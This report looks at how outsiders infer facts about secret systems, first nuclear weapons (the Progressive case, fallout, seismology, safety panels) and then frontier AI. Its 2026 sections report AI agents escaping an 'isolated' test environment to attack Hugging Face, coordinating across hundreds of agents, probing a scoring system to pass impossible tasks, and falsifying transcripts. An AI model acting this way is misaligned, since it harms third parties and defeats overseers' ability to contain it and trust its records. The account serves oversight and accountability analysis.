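Warren recognised that courts presume prior restraints to be unconstitutional, but he decided that the government had overcome the presumption, partly because of what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its right to free speech, but the error could be corrected later. Wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

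Invented numbers can show why this argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose there was a 10% chance that some country with atomic bombs wanted hydrogen bombs and had not found the idea, a 10% chance that the article would give such a country the idea, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that getting the weapons sooner would lead to a nuclear war. The chance that publishing would cause a nuclear war is then one in a million. If the war killed a billion people, that amounts to a thousand expected deaths, a much greater harm than cutting a fifth of a magazine article.

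Warren's calculation would also justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear physics, including the encyclopedias. If a possible loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it justifies suppression, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion. Warren also considered only the risk of annihilation from publishing the article. Kidder thought the illusion of secrecy gave people a false sense of security and distracted them from controlling plutonium and uranium. Morland and the Argonne physicists thought secrecy helped the arms race along by shutting out the public. If they were even slightly right, suppressing the article also carried some small risk of nuclear war, and Warren could not know which risk was larger.

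Warren made findings of fact before ruling, rather than treating any claim of danger as enough, and he found that some of the ideas were not public. But his findings were more tentative than his conclusion. He wrote that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country move faster, and that it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide. A few pages later he found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", the standard he needed for an injunction.

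The best defence of the ruling is that a court can lift an injunction later, but can't undo publication once foreign governments have read the article. The order was also temporary and did not restrict most of the article. People who want to withhold an AI model as dangerous can make the same argument. It is a good reason for a short delay while someone checks the claim, but a weaker reason for a long one, particularly if nobody neutral is checking it.

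Bethe gave a more specific defence in private letters to Kidder that year, published in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002). France had capable scientists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, he wrote, yet it took ten years after its first atomic bomb to develop one. He worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not find the idea on their own, and much less about West Germany and Japan, which might well work it out but had decided against nuclear weapons. He accepted that a country would face many other obstacles, but he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep secrecy as the first line.

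Kidder replied that any government serious about building a hydrogen bomb would have a team search the literature, which since 1976 had included a Soviet physicist's account of one of the central principles. The French had lacked that help, and their delay might have had other causes. A new programme would also need a series of test explosions, which could bring sanctions or even a military attack.

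In his last note, Bethe told Kidder "you are right" about two of the published articles, but still disagreed about France. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been out for years. He may have read too much into a few handwritten lines, because his latest points about the articles were only that one led readers to the Soviet paper and that drawings in the other revealed something the classification guide listed as secret. Neither side submitted the letters to the court.

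### Whether citizens need the details

Warren saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" of the bomb in order to debate policy. He was right about most people, who can support or oppose a ban on nuclear tests without knowing how a warhead works. Even the Argonne reviewers thought Morland could have made his case against secrecy with far less detail.

Morland replied that the details were his evidence. He was arguing that the secret was easy to find, and his article would do little to show that unless he had found it. He also thought officials could silence critics just by appearing to know something the critics didn't. Knoll told the court that publication would benefit the country by showing that its security did not depend on an "oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy".

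DeVolpi and colleagues argue, more practically, that the public relies on independent experts who need technical details. In the debate over missile defence in the 1960s and early 1970s, scientists outside the programme had to work out weapon concepts themselves to check official claims about how well the system would perform. Few citizens will ever read such calculations, but the public benefits if someone can do them. This is a strong reason to let outsiders study how weapons perform and fail, but a weaker one to print a diagram of a hydrogen bomb, except where the dispute is about secrecy itself.

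### Outsiders look for the secret

While the case ran, several people tested the government's claim that the ideas were not public. Without access to secrets, the Argonne physicists had already seen from basic physics that Morland's draft contained serious errors as well as plausible ideas. They could not tell how closely his diagrams matched a real warhead, or what he had left out. The government then declared in public affidavits that his description was essentially correct, which the physicists say nobody could have deduced from public information.

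They complained about this breach of security in a letter to Senator John Glenn, whose subcommittee dealt with nuclear proliferation. The Energy Department classified the letter, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it anyway. The censors were sometimes careless too, removing textbook page numbers from Postol's second affidavit but leaving the same references, with their page numbers, attached to his first.

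Joe Manning, a reporter at the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, searched public libraries and published what he found on 30 April and 1 May. The defence argued that his articles proved the ideas were available. Judge Warren dismissed the articles as speculative in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), issued in secret on 15 June, because Manning had written only that the bomb's inventors "may have" used a certain arrangement. Manning could hardly have honestly written anything firmer, because he had no clearance.

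The most damaging discovery came from the government's own library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The library's open shelves held weapon reports that officials had declassified by mistake, and the government agreed that one of them revealed all three ideas. GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), an investigation for Congress, found that one very sensitive document had been available from July 1975 until May 1979, and that nobody had recorded who read or copied it. The director of the Livermore laboratory had sworn in March that he personally reviewed all the public literature on hydrogen bombs, but he had evidently missed what was on the shelves at Los Alamos.

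Other documents had also been declassified by mistake. *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reports that about 6% of the documents in one rechecked group should have stayed secret.

Warren still refused to lift the injunction. He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and that whether foreign agents had obtained the secret could "only be a matter of conjecture". The first point may be sound law, since otherwise a clerk's mistake could declassify any document. But Warren had justified the injunction by the harm that would follow if other countries learned these ideas, so whether they already had was probably the most important fact in the case. He kept the injunction without knowing it. The uncertainty therefore favoured the government, even though the government was supposed to carry a heavy burden of proof.

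### The Hansen letter and the end of the case

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had been running a contest as a hobby. He invited people to design a hydrogen bomb from public information and sent the designs to the Energy Department for clearance. The first design that the department classified would win. He then put together his own design, without seeing Morland's article, and included it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The department classified the letter too.

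By then the magazine's appeal had reached a court in Chicago, which heard it in public on 13 September. The government now argued that the First Amendment did not protect technical information. On 15 September it obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing Hansen's letter, but the next day *The Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, published the letter in full. On 17 September the Justice Department announced it would drop its cases against the magazine and the student newspaper. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article unaltered in its November issue.

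The government said that Hansen's letter had revealed the secret. In the same issue, Knoll wrote in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that he had expected the government to withdraw at the first face-saving chance, because it was about to lose the case and might also lose the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. Knoll was hardly neutral, but his explanation fits the timing. The government had kept fighting after someone found the Los Alamos reports, which were just as revealing as the letter.

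### After publication

The Justice Department investigated possible crimes and announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone. The predicted spread of hydrogen bombs did not happen. About 24 years later, Morland counted the same five acknowledged hydrogen-bomb states as in 1979. India claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, which many experts doubt, and North Korea made the same claim in 2017. There is no public evidence that the article helped either country.

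This record is strong evidence against Warren's finding of immediate damage. It is weaker evidence against Bethe's fear that a few particular countries might one day save some time, because a government that had saved time would not have announced it. Still, the ideas have been in print for decades and hydrogen bombs have hardly spread, so the main obstacles were probably the ones Kidder described. The physicist Freeman Dyson first told Morland that the article would make millions of people suffer. By 1984 he had changed his mind and thought the article might even have helped, since designing such weapons no longer brought scientific glory.

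The government seems to have relaxed about publishing such information. When a congressional report on Chinese spying included a drawing of a modern US warhead, one critic called it a useful blueprint for Pakistan or India. FAS compared the drawing with Morland's article and found that it appeared to show little more than the article and that it repeated at least one of his mistakes.

The government dropped the case, so the appeals court never decided whether officials can suppress ideas that a private citizen has worked out from public sources. The magazine's lawyers asked for a ruling anyway, warning that the government could again obtain an injunction, keep it for as long as the secret lasted, and then drop the case before a higher court could rule.

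## Working out a secret from its outside effects

Officials could have refused Morland the documents and interviews he used to work out the hydrogen bomb's design, but they could not hide the flash, fallout and ground tremors of a nuclear test. These are outside effects, meaning things a secret system causes that people without access to it can observe. An outsider can measure an effect and work back to its cause, although the calculation usually depends on some fact about the system that the outsider has to guess.

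### The first atomic bomb in photographs

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Two years later it declassified photographs of the fireball, marked with a scale and the time since detonation. The British physicist G. I. Taylor used them to estimate the bomb's energy.

A more powerful explosion pushes the fireball out faster, and denser air slows it down. There is only one way to combine the density of the air (ρ), the radius of the fireball (R) and the time since detonation (t) into a quantity of energy (E):

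E ≈ ρR⁵/t²

The full formula also contains a constant close to 1. In the version that physics students usually learn, the fireball had a radius of 140 metres after 0.025 seconds. Air weighs about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, so the energy comes to about 10¹⁴ joules, or 25 kilotons of TNT. But Taylor, in *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion*, lists a radius of 130 metres at that moment, which gives 17 kilotons. The formula raises the radius to the fifth power, so reading 140 metres instead of 130 from a photograph increases the answer by nearly half.

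Díaz (2020) points out in *Explosion analysis from images* that a single photograph also can't show whether the formula is right. Taylor used 25 measurements to confirm that the fireball grew at the rate his theory predicted, from a radius of about 20 metres to 185. He then needed a number for how air behaves when a nuclear explosion heats and compresses it, which he could not measure. The values he tried gave yields from 9,500 to 34,000 tons of TNT. He settled on 16,800 tons as the most likely because he had reason to think that two complications roughly cancelled out.

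The bomb's yield was already public when Taylor published his estimate in 1950, so he was testing a method against a known answer. He had also been a consultant to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Díaz uses these facts to correct popular accounts, which often describe Taylor as an outsider who exposed a secret number.

Estimates of the Trinity test's yield have risen over time. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) recount in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* that scientists at Los Alamos first put the yield at about 18 kilotons and that the official figure later became 21. They then analysed 13 pieces of trinitite, the glass the explosion made from desert sand, and arrived at 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. Taylor's estimate from photographs was therefore about 20% below the official figure and a third below the newest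 one. That is a good result, given that the laboratory that built the bomb had an uncertainty of about 20% in its own original measurement.

Trinitite can also give a misleading yield. The Los Alamos method compares the leftover plutonium with the products of the plutonium that split. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, used radioactive caesium as the product in four samples and got a yield of 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons. They note that this is reasonably close to the energy from the plutonium core alone, and the core was not the only part of the bomb that released energy. Selby and colleagues had also warned that caesium settles out of a fireball differently from plutonium, so results vary widely between samples. Someone who had only this measurement might conclude that the government had claimed twice the bomb's true yield.

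### Fallout from the Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered questions at a press conference with President Eisenhower on 31 March. In a recording on the National Security Archive's page *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, he said openly that such a bomb could "take out a city". He was less frank about the ash, suggesting that chemicals in the coral, not radiation, had caused the fishermen's skin injuries.

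Government scientists had also described hydrogen bombs as "cleaner" than atomic bombs. Atomic bombs split heavy atoms such as uranium (fission), which leaves a lot of radioactive waste. Hydrogen bombs join light atoms (fusion), which leaves much less. The description was technically true, according to the Atomic Archive's *Re-Thinking Nuclear War*, but it left out that many hydrogen bombs got around half their energy from fission.

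Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and now worked at a London hospital, noticed that the ash did not fit the official description. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off. If fusion had supplied nearly all the rest of the energy, the ash should have contained only about one atomic bomb's worth of fission waste. Rotblat concluded from Japanese scientists' measurements of the ash from the boat that Bravo had a third stage, in which fast neutrons from the fusion split a layer of ordinary uranium around the bomb. This stage produced much of the energy and most of the fallout. The Japanese scientists had also found that the ash contained uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons hit ordinary uranium.

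In *Radiological Hazards* (1955), Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research laboratory, wrote that a hydrogen bomb produces 100 to 1,000 times as much radioactive material as an atomic bomb. Anyone could use this figure to repeat the argument. If the atomic bomb has a yield of 20 kilotons, the hydrogen bomb must get between 2 and 20 megatons from fission, far more than the atomic bomb that sets it off could produce. Later accounts attribute about 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons to fission, which is within that range.

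In February 1955, almost a year after the test, the commission reported that the fallout had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. The American physicist Ralph Lapp, another Manhattan Project veteran, worked back from the reported contamination to the quantity of fission products and also concluded that much of the energy had come from uranium. The commission had kept the design secret but published enough about the fallout for a physicist to deduce part of it.

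Journalists could follow the reasoning too. Time's *The U-Bomb* explained that a bomb powered mostly by fusion would not have left such large amounts of fission products, and pointed out that officials called Bravo "thermonuclear" but never a hydrogen bomb. *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1955), a scientist's account for general readers, described scaling up the known effects of atomic bombs and checking the result against radioactivity in the air far from the test sites.

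The Soviet Union was doing the same in secret. Its aircraft collected debris over Soviet and Chinese territory, and *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshal Islands* (Measurement Lab of the USSR Academy of Science, 1955) identified the American tests as thermonuclear from the debris's radiation. By August 1955, Emanuel's *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb* had inferred the three stages from fallout data, with some help from Rotblat's published article. Rotblat may have saved Soviet scientists a little work, but they had their own samples and were close to testing their own large hydrogen bomb, so secrecy about the third stage mostly kept it from the public.

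Fallout reveals what a bomb was made of, and that was enough to judge the claim that hydrogen bombs were clean. It reveals little about how the parts were arranged, which neither Rotblat nor Lapp found out and which Morland tried to discover in 1978.

### Strontium in children's teeth

The commission acknowledged that fallout contained radioactive strontium-90, but maintained that people were absorbing too little for it to matter. In December 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, Missouri, began to check how much their children were absorbing by asking parents to send in baby teeth.

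The body treats strontium much like calcium. When strontium falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build strontium into their bones and teeth. Baby teeth form before birth and in the first months of life, so each tooth records the strontium around at a known time. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so a tooth that falls out at the age of seven still contains about 85% of the strontium-90 it took in.

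The Baby Tooth Survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. Its director, the physician Louise Reiss, published the first results in *Science* in 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen as nuclear testing increased. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, before large hydrogen bomb tests. Collecting so many teeth helped because some children might drink more milk than others, and laboratories often had to combine many teeth to get a reliable reading.

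The survey was good evidence that children across an ordinary American city were absorbing fallout from tests hundreds or thousands of miles away. It did not show that fallout had made any child ill. A level 50 times higher than almost nothing can still be small, and the dispute about harm depended on how dangerous low doses of radiation are, which the survey did not measure. Officials could accept the measurements and still say that fallout was safe, but the public no longer had to take their word about the exposure.

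The government already had similar evidence from Project Sunshine, which had been measuring strontium-90 in human bones from around the world since 1953. The project was secret in its early years, and the people of St. Louis had to run their own smaller study.

### Soviet tests and the rock under Nevada

Testing a nuclear weapon underground traps most of the fallout, but it shakes the ground. Seismologists can detect a large explosion from thousands of miles away and usually tell it from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault.

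The size of the explosion is harder to work out. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground tests above 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Several academic seismologists replied that officials were misreading the Soviet signals because they had learned to read signals from tests in Nevada.

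For the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, seismologists later settled on a formula close to

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. A legal test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves, so the same explosion there appears weaker, by perhaps 0.35 of a magnitude. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would therefore overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 3. The legal test would look like 440 kilotons.

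The government and its critics had much the same recordings but disagreed about one number. Measuring it better required instruments in Kazakhstan. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install them, without going through the US government. By July, American seismologists were recording near the test site.

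The Americans did not record any Soviet nuclear tests at first, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1985. They recorded earthquakes and background noise instead, and learned how well the local rock carried seismic waves. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required them to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The stations were still useful, because the Americans could already detect the tests from abroad and needed the stations mainly to learn how to interpret what they detected.

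In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the seismic evidence was consistent with the Soviet Union keeping to the limit. That same year, the American and Soviet governments each measured one test at the other's site from close range, which gave them explosions of known size for calibrating seismic estimates.

Seismology is less reliable for detecting small nuclear tests. A country could muffle a small explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, so the absence of a seismic signal is much stronger evidence against a 150-kiloton test than against a 1-kiloton one.

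### Unreleased models break into Hugging Face

AI models can leave traces in other people's computers. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents, meaning models acting on their own over many steps, had carried out the whole attack. Using a log of more than 17,000 actions, the company could reconstruct what the agents had done and which passwords and other credentials they had reached, but it could not identify the model behind them. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions.

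Both suggestions were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale, and the other was a more capable "pre-release model". A week later OpenAI clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

The victim could therefore prove that the attack had happened, but only the attacker's owner could say which model had carried it out. Rotblat, by contrast, could work out the type of bomb from the chemistry of the ash. A log of commands is less distinctive because several models could have issued them. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, who might eventually have traced it, but the public learned the source within a week because OpenAI announced it.

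OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", but its models had got out of it and into another company's systems. Even this limited evidence was enough for outsiders to refute the safety claim without access to the models.

They knew much less about why the models had done it. OpenAI first said that the models had been trying to get the test's answers. In late July it let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigate. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

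The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts that number with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. Hugging Face's log had already suggested a larger attack because it recorded many short-lived computing environments, but the agents' messages were on OpenAI's systems.

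Wijk and colleagues had far better evidence than any outsider. They spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, and it brought them back twice to fill gaps they had identified. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that, except where they said so, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that, while drafting, they were conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

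Wijk and colleagues had more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts and pick out what mattered. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. Basic findings such as the number of agents are probably sound, because the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the transcripts. Their account of what the agents wanted is less certain.

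A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The comparison is fair in one respect, because an airline can't choose which hours of a flight the NTSB may examine.

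### Public evidence about Claude Mythos Preview

Under Project Glasswing, the organisations that got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic said the model was much better than earlier ones at both finding and exploiting flaws. Some people doubted this. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who summed up the company's position as "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself."

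Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to evaluate claims about Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities from public evidence. To check the claim about exploiting flaws, Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests into one score and plotted it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

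This evidence was public, but much of it came from people with access to the model. Some of the scores were Anthropic's own, and others came from organisations it had given access. One of these was the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was a step up. Epoch checked whether the scores agreed with each other and with past results. It also cleared up one dispute by explaining that some testers had found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 because they had used an early version. The version Anthropic gave its partners was considerably stronger.

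To check the claim about finding flaws, Epoch measured a possible outside effect, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations. In May 2026 the count was 262% above the 2025 average, or about 3.6 times as high. The rise coincided with Glasswing, a project to which Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models. The count could have risen by the same amount if the organisations had searched 3.6 times as hard with a model no better than the last one. Epoch concluded that it was unclear how much better the new model was at finding flaws.

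A better test would hold the effort constant, and a test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came close. Curl's maintainers had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that earlier models could find most of what Mythos Preview could, but curl is one of the most closely examined programs, so there may have been little left to find.

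Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, including digital fingerprints of some that it can't yet describe. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software. Only about 4% were therefore marked as fixed.

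The count raises doubts about the argument that holding back a model gives defenders time to repair their software, since most of them had apparently not used that time. Some repairs may not yet appear in the ledger, and some reports may concern flaws too minor to need a quick fix. But VulnCheck could raise these doubts without access to Mythos by using Anthropic's own records, much as Lapp had used the commission's fallout figures.

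### A proof from a model nobody else can use

An unreleased Claude model produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but mathematicians can check it without access to the model. Each step in a proof must follow from earlier steps or from established results, and if every step does, the theorem is true no matter who or what wrote the proof. Mathematicians can also translate a proof into a formal language and have a simple, well-tested program check each line.

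Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 2,021 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 43 × 47 is an answer without knowing how somebody found it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also be much easier to check than to find, though both would take vastly more work.

A company could not have got a valid proof by choosing flattering tests or grading its own answers generously, so the proof is unusually strong evidence of ability. Readers still have to trust Anthropic about how much the model contributed and how much the company's mathematician did, and they don't know how many other problems the model failed on or what the attempt cost.

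A brilliant mathematical proof by a model the public cannot see is hardly any evidence that the model is safe. Showing that a model will never help with a bioweapon or break out of a test environment requires ruling out every situation in which it might, and no single output can do that. If anything, the proof should make a careful reader more worried about what else the model can do.

### Overestimating training compute

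Outsiders also estimate how much computation a company used to train a model, since companies often don't say. They usually multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of training. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. The total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

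News reports and satellite photographs may show roughly how many chips are in a building, but not how the company used them. If it used only half of them for this model, and for 45 days instead of 90, the true total is a quarter of the estimate, about 4 × 10²⁵.

An outsider can estimate how much computation went into training a model by working out how much earlier training methods would have needed to produce one as capable. This estimate will be too high if training methods have improved since. If they have become three times as efficient, it will be three times the true figure.

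Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models were typically too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable in the world at release, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability, which would explain at least some of the overestimates.

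The mistake matters because governments have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulation, including in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Someone who relied on the outside estimates might think that a law covered models that fell below its threshold, and that limiting computing power would slow AI progress more than it would.

Without the training records, outsiders can't check Kaplan's correction either. Anthropic could help by publishing exact figures for a few older models. Estimators could then see how far off they had been and adjust their methods, as seismologists did once they had an explosion of known size. Figures for a model the company has already replaced would probably be of little use to rivals.

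### Dangers that leave no trace yet

Most of these inferences were possible only after something had happened, and often after someone had been hurt. The *Lucky Dragon*'s crew were already ill when scientists analysed the ash, and the boat's radio operator died that September. In St. Louis, children carried the strontium for years before their teeth fell out. People inside may know sooner. Axios headlined a 2026 article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that one of its models had first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June. Hugging Face had no way to learn of this until agents reached its own servers.

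Some dangers have no outside effect until it is too late. A warhead that would explode in a fire looks the same from outside as one that would not, until there is a fire. It could have a perfect safety record for decades, but that would be little evidence that the design is safe if the weapon had never been in a serious accident.

The same problem limited the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators had many transcripts, but these recorded only what the agents did when the obstacle was a scoring system. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They also could not test this by rerunning the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

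## Nuclear safety panels with access to secrets

Outsiders cannot measure a fault that has not yet caused an accident, so someone with inside access has to look for it. In the US nuclear weapons programme, panels of respected scientists have often done this job. Members get security clearances and accept the lasting duty of secrecy that Morland and his editors refused. They read the secret evidence, question the people who build the weapons and write a secret report. The public gets a shorter version.

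A congressional committee picked three physicists for a review in 1990. JASON, a group of scientists that has advised the government since 1960, chooses its own members. Government agencies pay for its studies through a contract with MITRE, a nonprofit that handles its administration. Neither kind of panel can publish Restricted Data unless the Energy Department releases it, and the panel is often reviewing that department or the weapons laboratories it funds.

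### The Drell panel

In May 1990, scientists from the weapons laboratories told a Senate subcommittee that bombers on alert should stop carrying a nuclear missile called the SRAM-A. The Washington Post (1990) reported that this unanimous advice seemed to surprise the Energy Department and the Pentagon. The defence secretary took the missile off those bombers in June. The House Armed Services Committee asked Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and veteran government adviser, to lead an independent review of nuclear weapons safety. The other members of his panel were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser.

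Their public report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), printed the official safety criteria, which dated from 1968:

- If the chemical explosive around the plutonium goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.
- In normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime.
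- In a fire, crash or other abnormal situation, that chance must be no more than one in a million per accident.

The United States had roughly 20,000 warheads at the time. If every one met the second criterion exactly, the chance of such a detonation somewhere in the stockpile would be about one in 50,000. No criterion limited the chance of scattering plutonium, which the chemical explosive can do without any nuclear yield. The panel estimated that plutonium scattered from one warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres.

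To meet the accident criterion, engineers put two special switches between the warhead's firing system and any stray electricity. According to the laboratories, each switch would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the switches fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million. But if whatever breaks the first switch also breaks the second in one of every hundred cases, both could fail in as many as one accident in 100,000, ten times the limit. Engineers therefore added a third part that stops working at a lower temperature than the switches do, so that a fire should disable the warhead before the switches fail.

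Nobody can confirm such a small probability by experiment, because it would take about three million staged accidents without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. The panel accepted that the numbers could not be verified for every possible accident, and advised officials to find the largest dangers and design them out. It also wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever said a weapon was safe. The weapons had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion, even when a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, but the panel warned officials not to become complacent because of this successful and lucky record.

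### The weapons that worried the panel

Only about half the stockpile had the two-switch system, and the SRAM-A missile was among the weapons without it. The panel feared that a loaded bomber might catch fire while its crew practised starting the engines, or that another aircraft might crash into it near the runway. People had raised these concerns several times since 1974. The panel noted that the missile came off alert only after the concerns became public.

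The Trident II, a new submarine missile, posed a harder problem. It could carry eight W88 warheads, arranged around its third-stage motor to save space. Both the motor's propellant and the conventional explosive in the warheads could detonate. An impact at about 100 miles an hour can set off the type of explosive used in the warheads, while a newer, insensitive type needs an impact at 1,200 or more. The panel was concerned that an accident while loading the missile might detonate the motor, which would then detonate the warheads, scattering plutonium or possibly producing a nuclear yield.

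The panel also published what the Navy would give up for a safer design. With the insensitive explosive, it would lose some explosive power, about 10% of the missile's range, or one of the eight warheads. A propellant that did not detonate would reduce the range by less than 4%. Loading the missile first and attaching the warheads afterwards would remove that particular danger without a redesign. The panel did not call the Trident II unsafe, but it said that officials lacked the data for a credible answer about its safety, and asked for an urgent policy review.

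The panel told the public a lot about a missile the Navy was still buying, but it kept its assessment of individual weapons in a secret chapter. The public report said that new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely than officials had believed. Readers could learn from this that some official reassurances had been wrong, but not which warheads were affected or whether the danger had doubled or risen a thousandfold.

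The panel's effect is hard to judge. In September 1991 the Bush administration ordered the retirement of all ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells that had worried safety experts, but the end of the Cold War was probably the main reason. The Los Alamos Study Group, a group critical of the weapons programme, concluded in its mid-1990s assessment *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, largely because the military had retired the weapons. The Trident II stayed in service with the W88 warhead, and Los Alamos National Laboratory was still making plutonium cores for that warhead in 2011.

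Earlier panels had achieved less. A presidential task group reported in 1985 that engineers had known since 1973 how to make the stockpile safer, but nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984. A 1988 review warned that attention to safety had waned. Officials acted on some of the advice, mainly by creating new committees. The Drell panel had the advantage of reporting to a committee of Congress, which could publish the findings and controlled money for the weapons.

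### How long plutonium cores last

The first stage of a modern warhead contains a plutonium core called a pit. Plutonium is radioactive, and as it decays it damages itself from within. The United States stopped making pits in quantity in 1989, so if old ones were about to fail it would need a new factory. In 2006 the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories were estimating how long pits would last, and the NNSA asked JASON to check their work. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, the public version of JASON's report, describe three kinds of evidence:

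- Results from past underground nuclear tests, which had used pits of various ages.
- Experiments on plutonium, including samples spiked with a faster-decaying form so that damage built up sooner.
- Computer simulations of how a warhead's first stage would perform as the properties of its plutonium changed.

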